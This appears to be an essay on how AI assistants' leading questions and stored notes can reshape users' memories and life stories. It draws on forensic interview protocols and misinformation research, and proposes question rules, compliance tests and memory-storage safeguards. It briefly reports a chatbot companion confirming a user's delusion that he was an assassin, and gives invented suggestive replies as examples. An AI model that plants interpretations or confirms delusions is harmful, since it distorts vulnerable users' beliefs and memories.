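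An assistant is one of many things outside a person's head that help form their life story. Richard Heersmink argues in *The narrative self, distributed memory, and evocative objects* (2018) that who we are is essentially our unfolding life story, and that the memories behind it are spread across our surroundings. Photos, diaries, souvenirs and digital logs trigger memories and sometimes form part of them. Osler (2025) explains in *Knowing oneself through and with AI* that, on this view, an object is more closely connected to someone's memory if, for example, they can reach it easily and have personalised it. Heersmink thinks digital records can benefit people by making their memories more detailed and reliable.

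If Heersmink is right, an assistant's stored note that "User has an undermining manager" could become part of the user's own memory, and so part of who the user is. *Who chooses your past?* (2026) criticises accounts like Heersmink's for explaining too little about how surroundings that store memories also shape them, by making some kinds of story easier to tell than others.

Fabry holds that listeners shape both the telling and the story, but she does not go so far as to claim that stories make up the self, and she pays more attention to harm. People also take the structure of their stories from templates common in their culture. Fabry argues that the dominant templates, which she calls master plots, can help to oppress people whose lives do not fit them. Her example is plots that favour having children. A language model learns from text full of such plots, including the familiar one about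 a boss who feels threatened by a talented employee.

Fabry thinks philosophers have concentrated too much on helpful listeners. She uses the term "narrative gaslighting" for cases in which someone maliciously interferes with another person's attempt to tell their own story. The perpetrator may attack the person's memory ("Are you sure this really happened?!"), their ability to interpret events, or their competence to apply a concept such as sexual harassment. Over time, the person stops trusting their own account. An assistant has no malice, so its mistakes would not meet this definition, but a user who is often asked such questions might still lose confidence in their account.

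Osler discusses benefits and dangers of three kinds of technology:

| Technology | A benefit | A danger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-tracking apps | Records of symptoms have helped women and their doctors to identify endometriosis | Numbers feel clearer than they are, and people may come to equate health with a step count |
| Stored photos, diaries and moods | A mood record can remind someone with depression that earlier episodes passed | A phone's sentimental video of family photos can make someone doubt their memory of an abusive relationship |
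| Chatbots | Lonely people can talk through their experiences and feel recognised | Users may defer to the chatbot's interpretation, or train it to confirm their own |

One of Osler's examples resembles the manager case. After a difficult day at work, she might tell Claude what happened, and it might reply that she was brave to have such an uncomfortable conversation. She might never have thought of the day as a test of courage. She thinks people may give such judgements too much authority because they treat chatbots partly as companions and partly as impartial technology.

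Osler also worries that users may have too much control. In 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle, where he had gone to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail, whom doctors later diagnosed with psychosis, believed he was a trained assassin, and his chatbot companion had told him he was. A friend might have questioned the story. Osler's argument is philosophical and doesn't establish how often either problem occurs, but it does imply that a test for acceptable influence has to address both, because a rule that protects users from an assistant's ideas may do nothing for a user whose own idea is the problem.

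### Three users and three replies

The second of the three cases below uses a fictional couple from *Toward an Agential Conception of Hermeneutical Injustice* (Dougherty, 2023). Clare's wife, Sarah, threatens her and throws things. Sarah insisted that they move far from Clare's family and friends, and she gets angry when Clare tries to make new friends. Clare knows what domestic violence is but tells herself that she provoked Sarah, or that Sarah had a bad day.

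| Case | What the user writes | A suggestive reply |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | "My manager moved my presentation to next week without asking me." | "How long has she been undermining you?" |
| Violence at home | "Sarah threatened me and threw a mug at me again. She'd had an awful day and I was late." | "When did the abuse start?" |
| A suspected conspiracy | "Council vans have parked outside three times since I complained about a contract. I think they're watching me." | "What are they trying to hide?" |

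Dougherty, who has volunteered at a shelter, reports that survivors often take a long time to recognise abuse. In a study she cites, young people frequently noticed controlling behaviour in other couples, but few recognised it in their own relationships. She also draws on the philosopher Katharine Jenkins, who lists myths that stop people from applying the concept of abuse to themselves, including that only men abuse and only women are abused, and that a genuine victim leaves at once. Both myths would make it harder for Clare to see her marriage as abusive.

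### Truth and openness

The most obvious test is whether the interpretation is true. This test works in Clare's case, because threats and thrown objects are abuse if her account is accurate. It also rules out what the chatbot told Chail. But an assistant cannot apply the test to the manager, whose motives nobody in the conversation knows, and the assistant usually cannot find out why a van is parked in a street. It also cannot assume that every suspicion of a conspiracy is false, because officials do sometimes hide things.

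Even if the facts were known, the choice of words would still matter, since "rescheduled" and "overrode" can both be accurate and still encourage different stories. Clanchy argues that people also have interests in keeping some experiences unintelligible to others, and in not being placed in categories that claim to explain a great deal about them. Clare might agree with every fact in the reply and still not want to be classed as "a victim of abuse" by the assistant or in its stored notes.

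A second test is whether the assistant states its interpretation openly or presupposes it. All three replies in the table fail this test. "You could see that as undermining, but I don't know why she did it" would pass, and the user could answer it directly. But an openly stated interpretation can still do great harm, as "Yes, the council is watching you" could. The test can also rule out a helpful question. "When did the abuse start?" presupposes abuse, but for some people in Clare's position it might be the first time anyone has used the word.

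It is also unclear how much being open about an interpretation protects users. The experiments on question wording did not compare presuppositions with assertions, and telling people about a writing assistant's bias did not stop it from shifting their opinions.

### Refusal and endorsement

A suggestion is not necessarily acceptable just because the user is free to refuse it. In a chat, a user can always type "No, she isn't." Writers in Bhat and colleagues' study felt more comfortable accepting suggestions because they could delete them. Whether people are really free to refuse depends on how much confidence they have in their own account. Someone who has spent years hearing that they misremember everything may find it hard to contradict a fluent assistant.

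Refusal is also poor evidence that a suggestion was wrong, because users who are free to refuse may still reject the more accurate interpretation. Clare may reject the word "abuse" because she believes that women don't abuse their partners. The user who suspects the council could dismiss an innocent explanation as naive and welcome the question about what officials are hiding.

Another possible test is whether the person would endorse the influence if they saw how it worked. Wood's group passes easily because its members knew where their term came from and campaigned for other people to adopt it. The test also helps explain what is wrong with the manager reply. If the user learned that the idea of undermining came from a phrase in a question, based on nothing they had said, they might well take it back. Some of the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study reacted similarly, regretting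 messages the assistant had written for them.

The difficulty is deciding when to ask. Clare might resent the word "abuse" today and be grateful for it in two years, after she has left. The user with the vans might endorse the assistant's encouragement at every stage, because each reply makes the conspiracy look more real. An influence that changes people's beliefs also changes how they judge that influence. We could instead ask what the person would think if they knew all the facts, but then an assistant would need to know them too, which was the problem with asking whether an interpretation is true.

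### Alternatives

The last test, which suits the manager case best, is whether the assistant gives other interpretations alongside its own. The manager may have wanted to weaken the user's position, a client may have asked for the later date, or the manager may have forgotten to ask. The evidence does not favour any of these, and a user who sees all three is less likely to take the first for granted. But each alternative is also a suggestion, and a user who was only mildly annoyed may first think of sabotage on seeing it in a list. This is one reason for cognitive therapists to ask clients to come up with other explanations themselves.

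For Clare, a balanced list could do harm. "It might be abuse, or Sarah might be under stress" repeats the excuse Clare already makes and gives it the assistant's support. Falbo's point about crowding out applies here, because Clare has the right concept but also has too many others that seem to fit. With the vans, a list that puts surveillance next to roadworks makes the two look equally likely, although three parked vans are very weak evidence of surveillance.

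These cases differ in how much of the interpretation the user's own account already supports. Clare has described a threat and a thrown mug, and her "again" means that this was not the first time. An assistant can therefore name the pattern and say which of these details it rests on, so that she can disagree with a detail as well as with the word. The manager changed a date once, which does not show a pattern. The cases also differ in the risk of saying nothing. Clare could be hurt, while the other user loses very little by waiting a day before deciding what the manager meant, and can ask her.

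This is still not a complete answer for the user who suspects the council. Anyone convinced of a plot can supply more details when asked, and a sincere account of twenty parked vans would look like stronger evidence than Clare's short message. An assistant has to judge what the details show as well as how many there are, and it has only one person's description to go on.

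## Interview protocols that avoid leading questions

An assistant that hears about an event from only one person can at least try not to add to that person's account when asking about it. Police officers and social workers often have the same problem, because a victim may be the only witness. Since the 1980s, psychologists have developed ways to question people without supplying the answers.

Most of these protocols start with open invitations and leave specific questions until late. Lamb, Orbach and colleagues explain in *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness* (2007) that "Tell me what happened" makes people search their own memories, whereas a question such as "Did he touch you?" only requires them to recognise something the interviewer has suggested.

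### The Cognitive Interview

Edward Geiselman, Ronald Fisher and their colleagues developed the Cognitive Interview in 1984 for police to use with cooperative witnesses. The interviewer gives the witness four instructions:

1. Return to the scene in your mind, including the surroundings and how you felt.
2. Report everything, even details that seem unimportant.
3. Tell the events again in a different order, for example starting from the end.
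4. Describe the events from someone else's viewpoint, such as the cashier's.

The first instruction is based on the finding that people remember more when conditions at recall resemble those at the event. The third and fourth are based on the assumption that a memory can be retrieved in several ways. The witness gives an account without interruption, and the interviewer bases later questions on it.

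*The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010) reviewed 25 years of research on the method. Compared with other interviews, the cognitive interview produced a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors. It did not make people more likely to report things that were not there at all (confabulation). Older adults benefited more than younger ones.

These findings matched an earlier meta-analysis of 55 comparisons with nearly 2,500 people, in which the Cognitive Interview increased correct details by 0.87 standard deviations and incorrect ones by 0.28. About 85% of the details people reported were correct, compared with 82% in standard interviews. For example, a hypothetical witness who gives 100 details in a standard interview might get 82 right and 18 wrong. If the same witness gave 140 details in a Cognitive Interview, 119 would be right and 21 wrong, so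 the account would be slightly more accurate overall but contain three more errors.

Horry et al. (2020) suggest that the extra errors arise because people lower their threshold for reporting a detail. Someone told to report everything will mention things they would otherwise have left out as too uncertain. A user who gives an assistant a long account may do the same, and the assistant cannot tell which details were guesses.

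The fourth instruction, to describe an event from another person's perspective, would work badly for an assistant. A witness who is asked what the cashier saw has to imagine at least part of the answer, and a user who is asked how a meeting looked to their manager would probably start guessing at the manager's motives. In the imagination inflation experiments, people became more confident that events had happened after imagining them.

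### The NICHD protocol for children

Researchers at the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) in the United States wrote a more detailed script for interviewing children who may have been abused. They wrote it because interviewers rarely followed general advice to ask open questions. Lamb and colleagues describe these steps:

1. **Ground rules.** The interviewer explains that the child should tell the truth, can say "I don't know" or "I don't understand", and should correct the interviewer's mistakes.
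2. **Practice narrative.** After some friendly conversation, the child describes a recent neutral event, such as a holiday, from beginning to end. This shows the child how much detail to give.
3. **Raising the topic.** The interviewer asks why the child has come, and uses more focused prompts only if the child does not mention the suspected event.
4. **Open invitations.** The interviewer says "Tell me everything that happened" and follows up with "Then what happened?"
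5. **Cued invitations.** The interviewer repeats something the child has mentioned and asks for more about it.
6. **Focused questions.** The interviewer asks for missing facts about things the child has mentioned, and only then, if crucial details are still missing, about things the child has not mentioned.

After the child's first account, the interviewer also asks whether the event happened "one time or more than one time". This question offers both options without favouring either. By contrast, "How long has she been undermining you?" presupposes that it happened more than once.

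The researchers classify prompts by how much the interviewer adds. The table applies their categories to the postponed presentation, assuming the user has mentioned going to see the manager and called her "she".

| Type of prompt | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Asks for free recall | "Tell me everything that happened." |
| Cued invitation | Asks for more about something the person mentioned | "You said you went to see her. Tell me more about that." |
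| Directive | Asks for a particular fact about something the person mentioned | "When did you go to see her?" |
| Option-posing | Raises something new for the person to confirm, deny or choose | "Was she trying to undermine you?" |
| Suggestive | Assumes something the person has not said, or signals the expected answer | "How long has she been undermining you?" |

Protocol interviewers may use option-posing prompts as a last resort, but the researchers strongly discourage suggestive ones.

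Lamb and colleagues report field studies in four countries that compared interviews with and without the protocol. Interviewers who followed it used at least three times as many open prompts and about half as many option-posing and suggestive ones. Even preschoolers responded well to open prompts, which produced about half of the relevant details they gave and more than 80% of their first disclosures of sexual abuse. Option-posing and suggestive prompts still produced about a quarter of the details in protocol interviews.

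The field studies are better evidence about interviewers' questions than about children's accuracy, because investigators seldom know what happened. Researchers do know in laboratory studies, which consistently find that children's answers to open prompts are more accurate. Some field studies looked for contradictions within a child's account instead of checking it against the facts. *Taking stock* (2019) cites such research as evidence that option-posing prompts produce more inconsistent statements.

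### PEACE and the Méndez Principles

Police in England and Wales adopted the PEACE model in the early 1990s, after several wrongful convictions based on false confessions. The name stands for five stages:

- **Planning and preparation.** Officers review the evidence and decide what they need to find out.
- **Engage and explain.** They build rapport and explain how the interview will work.
- **Account, clarification and challenge.** They obtain a full account, ask about gaps, and then raise any conflicts with other evidence.
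- **Closure.** They go over the account with the person, who can correct it or add to it.
- **Evaluation.** They consider what they have learned and how well they conducted the interview.

The officer saves any challenge until the person has given a full account, so a listener can tell which ideas the person had before the officer introduced new ones. An assistant could likewise wait until a user has described the postponement before mentioning that a client might have asked for it.

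The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering* (2021) set standards for interviews by police, intelligence and military officials around the world. People usually call them the Méndez Principles, after Juan Méndez, the former United Nations investigator on torture who called for them. They link interviewing technique to legal safeguards such as the right to silence, access to a lawyer and full recording, but do not promote any particular interviewing model. A United Nations police manual based on the principles calls them the first minimum international requirements for good practice in lawful interviewing.

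The Principles also warn that interviewers who expect a confession are more likely to ask leading questions, and advise interviewers to look for explanations that contradict their first impression. Interviewers should also avoid sounds and gestures that seem to agree or disagree with what someone says. An assistant's equivalent of an approving nod might be "That makes complete sense". Accurate summaries can help people remember, but poorly worded ones may contaminate their accounts.

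### How interviewers slip back into leading questions

Interviewers often learn the recommended practices in training but keep interviewing as they did before. Pompedda (2017) cites a Norwegian study that found no improvement over 22 years in interviews with children, despite considerable investment in training. According to Lamb and colleagues, even well-trained interviewers have broken the recommendations while believing they were following them.

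*The Effects of Intensive Training and Ongoing Supervision* (Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues, 2002) compared four kinds of training among 21 experienced investigators in Israel, matching 96 interviews conducted after training with 96 the same investigators had conducted before. Those who attended a week-long workshop used an average of 5.2 invitations per interview beforehand and 5.8 afterwards. Those who learned the NICHD protocol, attended monthly seminars and received feedback on their own interviews went from 4.5 to 18.9. A group that received the protocol and the seminars without individual feedback improved about as much, from 7.0 to 19.6, though it conducted only 17 of the interviews. Studying colleagues' transcripts together in seminars may therefore be enough without individual feedback.

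Interviewers can lose these gains within six months. *Is Ongoing Feedback Necessary to Maintain The Quality of Investigative Interviews* (Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues, 2002) studied eight American police officers who had received detailed feedback and regular group training for about a year. It compared 37 interviews from that period with 37 similar ones from the six months after the support ended.

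| Measure | During feedback | In the next six months |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 34% of prompts | 20% |
| Directive prompts | 35% | 37% |
| Option-posing prompts | 24% | 33% |
| Suggestive prompts | 7% | 11% |
| Prompts before the first option-posing or suggestive one | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| Relevant details from the child | 211 | 137 |

The study had few officers and no group that continued to receive feedback, so other changes during those months could have contributed. However, all five officers with more than one interview in each period used proportionally fewer invitations afterwards.

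A language model does not forget its training when supervision ends, but telling it to avoid leading questions may not be enough. A voice model that interviewed students about AI often asked several questions at once, despite its instructions. Someone has to read the transcripts to check whether the interviewer followed the protocol.

### Methods for describing inner experience

Forensic interviewers mainly want to know what happened. In two other methods, interviewers ask what an experience was like for the person, which is closer to what a self-narrative contains.

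The psychologist Russell Hurlburt began to develop Descriptive Experience Sampling in the 1970s. Participants carry a device that beeps at random a few times a day. At each beep, they note what was in their experience just before it. Within about a day, an interviewer discusses the notes with them. The interviewer essentially asks one question, "What, if anything, was in your experience at the moment of the beep?" The words "if anything" allow participants to answer "nothing".

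Participants repeat this over several days, and the interviewers treat the first day mainly as practice. Both sides have to learn to set their presuppositions aside, which Hurlburt calls bracketing. Suppose a participant says, "I was thinking that I should call my sister." Many people assume that thinking happens in words, so an interviewer might ask, "What were you saying to yourself?" Hurlburt's method would have the interviewer ask instead how the thought appeared, if it appeared in any particular way. The participant might describe a sentence, a picture of the sister or a thought with no words or images.

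In a 2008 study of 30 students, Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt found inner speech in about a quarter of the sampled moments, and some students reported none. The method also excludes general claims and causal explanations. The user with the postponed presentation could report a flash of anger at 11:14, but "I let people walk over me" would not count because it doesn't describe that moment.

The micro-phenomenological interview, which Claire Petitmengin developed from earlier work by Pierre Vermersch, explores one past experience. The interviewer helps the person choose a specific occasion and recall where they were and what they saw and heard. If the person starts to explain or judge the experience, the interviewer leads them back to describing it with questions that supply no content, such as "What happened then?" and "How did you know?" The interviewer also repeats the description in the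 person's own words and asks for corrections.

Critics doubt that these methods only describe experience. In their 2007 book *Describing Inner Experience?*, Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel interviewed a young woman about her experience at each beep and debated whether to believe her answers. Schwitzgebel worried that her theories about her own mind, or the pressure to give the interviewers an answer, might shape what she reported. Hurlburt thinks careful questioning can greatly reduce such influences. He notes that the results often surprise participants, including people who were sure they talked to themselves constantly. Their surprise is evidence that they aren't merely repeating what they already believed, but they might have picked up a new belief from the interviewer.

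Petitmengin and three colleagues tested their interview method in 2013 by repeating the swapped-photograph experiment on choice blindness. People who had first described their choice in a guided interview detected 80% of the swaps, compared with at most 26% in the original experiment. The interview seems to have made people harder to mislead about their choices. However, it also made them think longer about the chosen face, so the result does not prove that they accurately described how they chose.

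Petitmengin and Michel Bitbol have argued that researchers should judge a description by its coherence and by how carefully the person produced it, not by whether it matches an earlier experience, since nobody can compare the two. But a false account can be coherent too. If a user felt vaguely bad on seeing the new date and, after twenty minutes of questions, describes "a feeling of being erased", the interview may have uncovered that feeling or helped to produce it. Researchers could randomly assign people to interviewers with different expectations and compare the descriptions. A difference between the groups would reveal the interviewers' influence, but agreement would not prove the descriptions true.

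### The manager conversation by protocol

Consider an invented conversation of six turns, three by the user and three by the assistant.

In the leading version, the user writes, "My manager moved my presentation to next week without asking me," and the assistant asks, "How long has she been undermining you?" The user answers, "About six months, I think." The assistant replies, "That sounds humiliating. What else has she done to hold you back?" The user says, "She cut my slot short in March, I suppose." The assistant concludes, "So she's been sabotaging you since at least March, and you've had enough."

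In the protocol version, the user begins with the same message, but the assistant replies, "Tell me what happened, from the beginning. If I get anything wrong, please correct me." The user writes, "I saw on Tuesday that it had moved, so I went to see my manager. I've been annoyed ever since." The assistant says, "You went to see your manager. Tell me more about that." The user replies, "She said a client had asked for the later date and she'd forgotten to tell me. I'd been up until two finishing the slides, so I didn't say much." The assistant summarises, "You saw on Tuesday that the presentation had moved, and you went to see your manager. She said a client had asked for the later date and she'd forgotten to tell you. You'd been up until two finishing the slides, so you didn't say much, and you've been annoyed ever since. Is anything wrong or missing?"

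The first change replaces a suggestive question with an open invitation, so the user no longer has to accept or reject the idea of undermining. It also adds a ground rule from the NICHD protocol that asks the user to correct the assistant's mistakes. Most users know they can do this, but asking them explicitly may make them less likely to let a small mistake pass.

In the leading version, the second reply names an emotion the user has not mentioned and asks only for more offences. The protocol version uses a cued invitation, which leaves room for the manager's explanation. The assistant still influences the conversation through its choice of cue. If it had said, "You've been annoyed ever since. Tell me more about that," the user might have said more about the late night and less about the client.

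The last change is to the summary. "Sabotaging" goes further than anything the user has said, and "you've had enough" presents a decision that the user may then feel bound by. The protocol version stays close to the user's words and attributes the explanation to the manager without endorsing it. The assistant can now call the manager "she" because the user has.

The answers are invented, and a real user might respond to the open invitation with "She's been undermining me for months." The assistant could then say, "You said she's been undermining you. Tell me about the most recent time." "Undermining" would be the user's own word, but describing more examples might still strengthen the belief, as arguing a case did in the experiments on retelling. A protocol can't prevent this because it restricts only what the interviewer adds.

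### Time, comfort and advice

These methods take time. A Cognitive Interview takes longer than an ordinary police interview, and Descriptive Experience Sampling takes days. A user who wants help with a two-line email to their manager will not want to give a practice narrative first.

Forensic interview methods aim to produce accurate accounts, not to make people feel better. The original NICHD protocol included rapport-building, but Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that it did little to address children's reasons for staying silent. More than a third of suspected victims do not report abuse in formal interviews. *Changes in Interviewers Use of Supportive Techniques during the Revised Protocol* (2017) cites studies in which abused children were more likely to disclose abuse to supportive interviewers.

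A revised version of the protocol therefore puts more emphasis on support. The Nuffield Foundation's *Timely disclosures mean timely interventions* (2019) reports that Israeli interviewers became more supportive and the children more cooperative as the interviewers trained in this version. Each change could have encouraged the other. An interviewer can offer support without confirming a child's account, for example by saying "Take your time". An assistant could do the same for a user who is upset.

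None of these protocols explains how to give advice. If a user asks, "Should I complain about her?", replying "Tell me more about that" again may soon seem evasive. The protocols also assume that somebody else will act on what the interviewer learns. If Clare tells a police officer that her wife threatens her and throws things, the officer does not need to explain during the interview that this is abuse, because the officer can pass her statement to prosecutors and refer her to a support service. But if Clare confides only in an assistant, nobody else will read her account.

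## Safeguards and the evidence for each

Police interviewers have supervisors who can read their transcripts and point out leading questions. Users of an assistant have to rely on their own caution and on whatever safeguards the developer has built in. Most experiments on safeguards have tested ways to make people more cautious, and few have tested changes to what an assistant says.

### Labels and warnings

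The easiest safeguard to add is a notice that a text came from an AI system or may contain mistakes. This notice should prompt readers to compare the text with what they already know.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the notice that ChatGPT displayed. In the first of two experiments, most of the 603 participants read a one-sided article, written mostly by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. One group then saw the words "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The notice did not reliably change how far they accepted the article's claims. Another group first read an explanation of why AI systems produce biased or invented statements. They came to trust AI-generated information less in general but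 relied on this article about as much as anyone else.

The second experiment, with 620 people, added a debunking after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised criticisms of the theory. The debunking reduced the article's influence. People who received both the explanation and the debunking did not differ reliably from people who read only a short neutral text about economics. The researchers concluded that the combination removed the influence entirely, but their statistical evidence that none remained was weak.

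Debunking requires someone who knows which claims are wrong. Nobody can fact-check "She's undermining you" without knowing the manager's reasons, so an assistant can usually give only the general notice, which had no measurable effect. The experiments also measured opinions about taxes, not memories.

Another weakness of labels is that readers may soon forget them. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) found that 101 people were poor at remembering whether a person or an AI system had written what they read. Labels can also mislead. The Debrief describes a study in which an AI label made false science posts on social media more credible and correct ones less trusted. In Sim and colleagues' study of accident summaries, an AI label made no difference.

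Warnings have worked much better in eyewitness experiments. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined 25 studies in which researchers warned people after they had read or heard misinformation, immediately before the memory test. It measured the effect of misinformation with odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the number of correct answers divided by the number of incorrect ones. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, so a ratio of 1 means that misinformation had no effect. With a warning, the ratio fell from 3.40 to 1.47 for memory of the original details and from 4.84 to 2.10 for reports of the false details.

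Suppose that, among people not exposed to misinformation, 80% remember a detail correctly and 10% report the false version. The average ratios then imply the figures in the other two rows.

| Group | Remember the original detail | Report the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| No misinformation | 80% | 10% |
| Misinformation without a warning | 54% | 35% |
| Misinformation followed by a warning | 73% | 19% |

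Blank and Launay say that warnings reduced the misinformation effect to 43% of its size, which they calculated by dividing one odds ratio by the other. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so this calculation understates how well the warnings worked. In the table, misinformation lowered the share of correct answers by 26 percentage points without a warning and by only 7 with one.

The warnings ranged from a hint that an account might contain errors to a statement of exactly which detail was false, and the more specific ones were not reliably more effective. The most effective warnings came from three studies in which researchers explained why they had planted the misinformation. An assistant has no such explanation, since it does not plant suggestions for a purpose. The warnings did almost no harm to memories that the misinformation had not affected.

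A much larger review, *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, covers 480 studies with 59,079 participants and also finds that warnings given after the misinformation reduce its effect. Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020) reports that warnings given beforehand can help too. In *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (2024), instructions that alerted people to misinformation also made their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. But a warning may have to come soon. In experiments where people had recalled an event before they met misinformation about it, a warning reduced the misinformation's effect if it came the same day but not if it came 24 hours later.

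The eyewitness warnings may have worked because people could consult their own memory of the event, whereas few readers of the economics article knew enough to spot its flaws. If so, a warning should help the user with the postponed presentation more with facts than with motives. It should also name a particular suggestion. Before helping with a complaint, for example, an assistant could write, "You told me she moved the date without asking, but I introduced the word 'undermining.'" Such a reminder has not been tested in ordinary chats.

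### Looking for errors and checking the record

People who are warned that a text may be wrong may still read it passively. The police-report study by Spearing and colleagues tested two ways to make them check. The 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false details. Some had to find errors in the report, and some watched footage of the incident from an officer's body-worn camera.

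The false details impaired participants' memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. The article describes both safeguards as "largely effective", but *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract by the same team, calls the protection "partial".

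Watching the footage is only a partial safeguard, because a report can influence how people remember it. Discover's *Even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled* describes earlier research, by a team that included one of the same psychologists, in which false police reports led people to remember things the video had not shown. Watching the footage also takes some of the time an AI-written report is supposed to save.

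An assistant can easily ask users to look for errors by asking "What did I get wrong?" This implies that a summary contains mistakes, so it should prompt a closer reading than "Is that right?", which people can answer with a quick yes. Users rarely have recordings of the events they describe, so the closest substitute is the first message they typed, along with any emails from the time. The first message records only what the user said before the assistant replied, which may differ from what happened. And in McGregor and Holmes's experiments on quarrels, students who reread all the facts still blamed the person they had argued against.

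### Recording one's own account first

People could also write down what they remember before anyone can influence it. Psychologists designed the Self-Administered Interview for this purpose, because police often cannot question every witness soon after a crime. Working alone, witnesses picture the scene and recall how they felt, report everything without guessing, describe the offenders, sketch the layout, and answer questions about other witnesses, vehicles and viewing conditions. Gabbert, Hope and Fisher, in *Protecting eyewitness evidence*, found that it produced more correct details than a free written account, and as many as a Cognitive Interview.

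Whether an early account protects people against later suggestions is less clear. *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect* (Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson, 2024) cites studies in which it did, but its own experiment found no such benefit. In that experiment, 141 students watched a film of two men tricking their way into an elderly couple's home. Some students then completed the interview, others wrote a free account, and the rest did neither. One or two weeks later, everyone read a news article with eight false details, such as the wrong make of car, and took a multiple-choice test. The three groups chose the false details about equally often, though students who had given either kind of early account made fewer mistakes overall. The study had enough participants to detect only large differences, so it could have missed a small benefit.

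Recalling an event early can make people more suggestible. In *Recalling a witnessed event increases eyewitness suggestibility*, Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009) showed 36 students an episode of the television series *24*. Half the students then answered 24 questions about it, while the others played a computer game. About 25 minutes later, all of them heard a recap that changed eight details. For example, a terrorist in the episode knocks out a flight attendant with a syringe, but some students heard that he used a rag soaked in chloroform. On the final test, students who had answered the early questions reported about 20 percentage points more of the false details than those who had not. The difference was similar among 60 older adults.

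In a further experiment, the researchers asked 48 students to report everything they could remember for each question, whatever its source. The early questions again increased reports of the false details, by 21 points, but students in both groups recalled the true versions about equally often (54% and 52%). The early questions seem to have helped students learn the false details without erasing the true ones. Perhaps students listened more carefully to the parts of the recap they had just been asked about. The researchers also found signs that recalling a memory makes it temporarily more open to interference.

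The review of 480 studies found that early testing made no significant difference on average, so writing an early account does not dependably protect memory. The account is still useful evidence of what a person said before a suggestion reached them. If the user with the postponed presentation writes a few lines before opening a chat, they can later check whether the idea of undermining was already in their account. However, writing takes time, and a slanted note written in anger could change later memories and judgements, as in the experiments on retelling.

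The order of reading may also matter. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged four products after reading customer reviews and an AI summary. The summary influenced them more when they read it before the reviews, and they often underestimated its influence. Judging a product such as a dog leash is very different from interpreting a quarrel, but the result is some reason to reread a manager's email before asking an assistant to summarise it.

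### Rules for an assistant's questions

All the safeguards so far leave the suggestion in place and ask the user to resist it. An assistant could instead make fewer suggestions. The interview protocols, together with the problems that arise in advice, point to four rules:

1. When a user starts to describe an experience, begin with an open invitation.
2. Use the user's own words for people, acts and feelings, and do not add a motive or a pattern.
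3. Present any interpretation as a guess, name the details it rests on, and give at least one alternative.
4. When the user wants practical help, give it without making them tell the whole story first.

The first rule has the best support, since witnesses answer open prompts more accurately than focused ones. The second follows from experiments in which a question presupposed a barn or a school bus. The third has weaker support, because researchers have not compared stated interpretations with presupposed ones, and each alternative is itself a suggestion. The fourth keeps the assistant useful for everyday requests.

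Suppose the user asks, "Should I complain about her?" An assistant that follows the rules might reply, "She moved your presentation without asking you, and it's fair to raise that. It could have been deliberate, or she may have forgotten to tell you. If you don't know which, I'd ask her why before making a formal complaint." This reply gives advice and shows which parts are guesses. The user could still object that they wanted support and the reply focused on what was uncertain.

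Repeating the user's words also has a drawback when the words are loaded. If someone calls their husband a narcissist, a reply about "your narcissistic husband" treats the accusation as an agreed fact. "You called him a narcissist. What did he do?" attributes the accusation to the user, though some users will take it as doubt.

### Testing whether a model follows the rules

A developer could test compliance in these steps:

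1. Write several hundred opening messages about ordinary troubles, and list what each message states.
2. Have a second model play the user for ten or more turns, because an assistant may start well and lapse later.
3. Mark every person, act, motive, feeling and pattern that the assistant introduces. The negation test will find many of the presuppositions.
4. Score each question without looking at the user's answer, so that a fully successful suggestion does not count as a mild one.
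5. Have people score a sample of the same conversations, and report how well they agree with each other and with any model used as a scorer.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

Finding no leading questions is stronger evidence when the test covers more questions. If an assistant asks 300 questions and none is leading, testers can be about 95% confident that the true rate of leading questions in similar conversations is below 1%. If it asks 30 and none is leading, they can say only that the rate is probably below 10%.

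A developer could pass this test without helping anyone, because it measures what the assistant writes, not what users come to believe. The effects of such rules on users are largely untested. The closest attempt is Zhou and colleagues' small study of witness statements written with GPT.

A randomised trial comparing an ordinary assistant with one that follows the rules would need roughly 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations. That was the size of the lasting effect in Velez and colleagues' social media experiment. Researchers should also ask whether users found the assistant helpful, since people may abandon a careful assistant for one that takes their side.

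### Summaries and stored memory

A stored suggestion can return long after the user has forgotten where it came from. Developers could reduce this risk by storing the user's own words separately from the model's conclusions. Each quotation would include its date and the question it answered, and each conclusion would link to the words that support it. For the manager conversation, a quotation entry might read, "'About six months, I think', in reply to 'How long has she been undermining you?'" A reader or a later version of the model could then trace the idea of undermining to the question.

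English lawyers face a similar restriction when drafting certain witness statements, which may not go beyond the record of what the witness said. A developer could apply the same standard to summaries by having a second model compare each sentence with the conversation and remove or mark anything without support. This would catch an invented claim that the manager turned down a proposal. It would be less reliable with "User has a difficult relationship with their manager", which has some basis in the conversation.

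Users should be able to correct both the records of what they said and the conclusions the model drew. They may have misspoken or learned something new, such as the client's request for a later date, and the model's conclusions may be wrong. When a user changes an entry, the system should withdraw any conclusions that depended on it. Otherwise, an entry about the user's low confidence could remain after the user had corrected the claim of six months of undermining that it was based on. The system should also show which entries it used for each reply.

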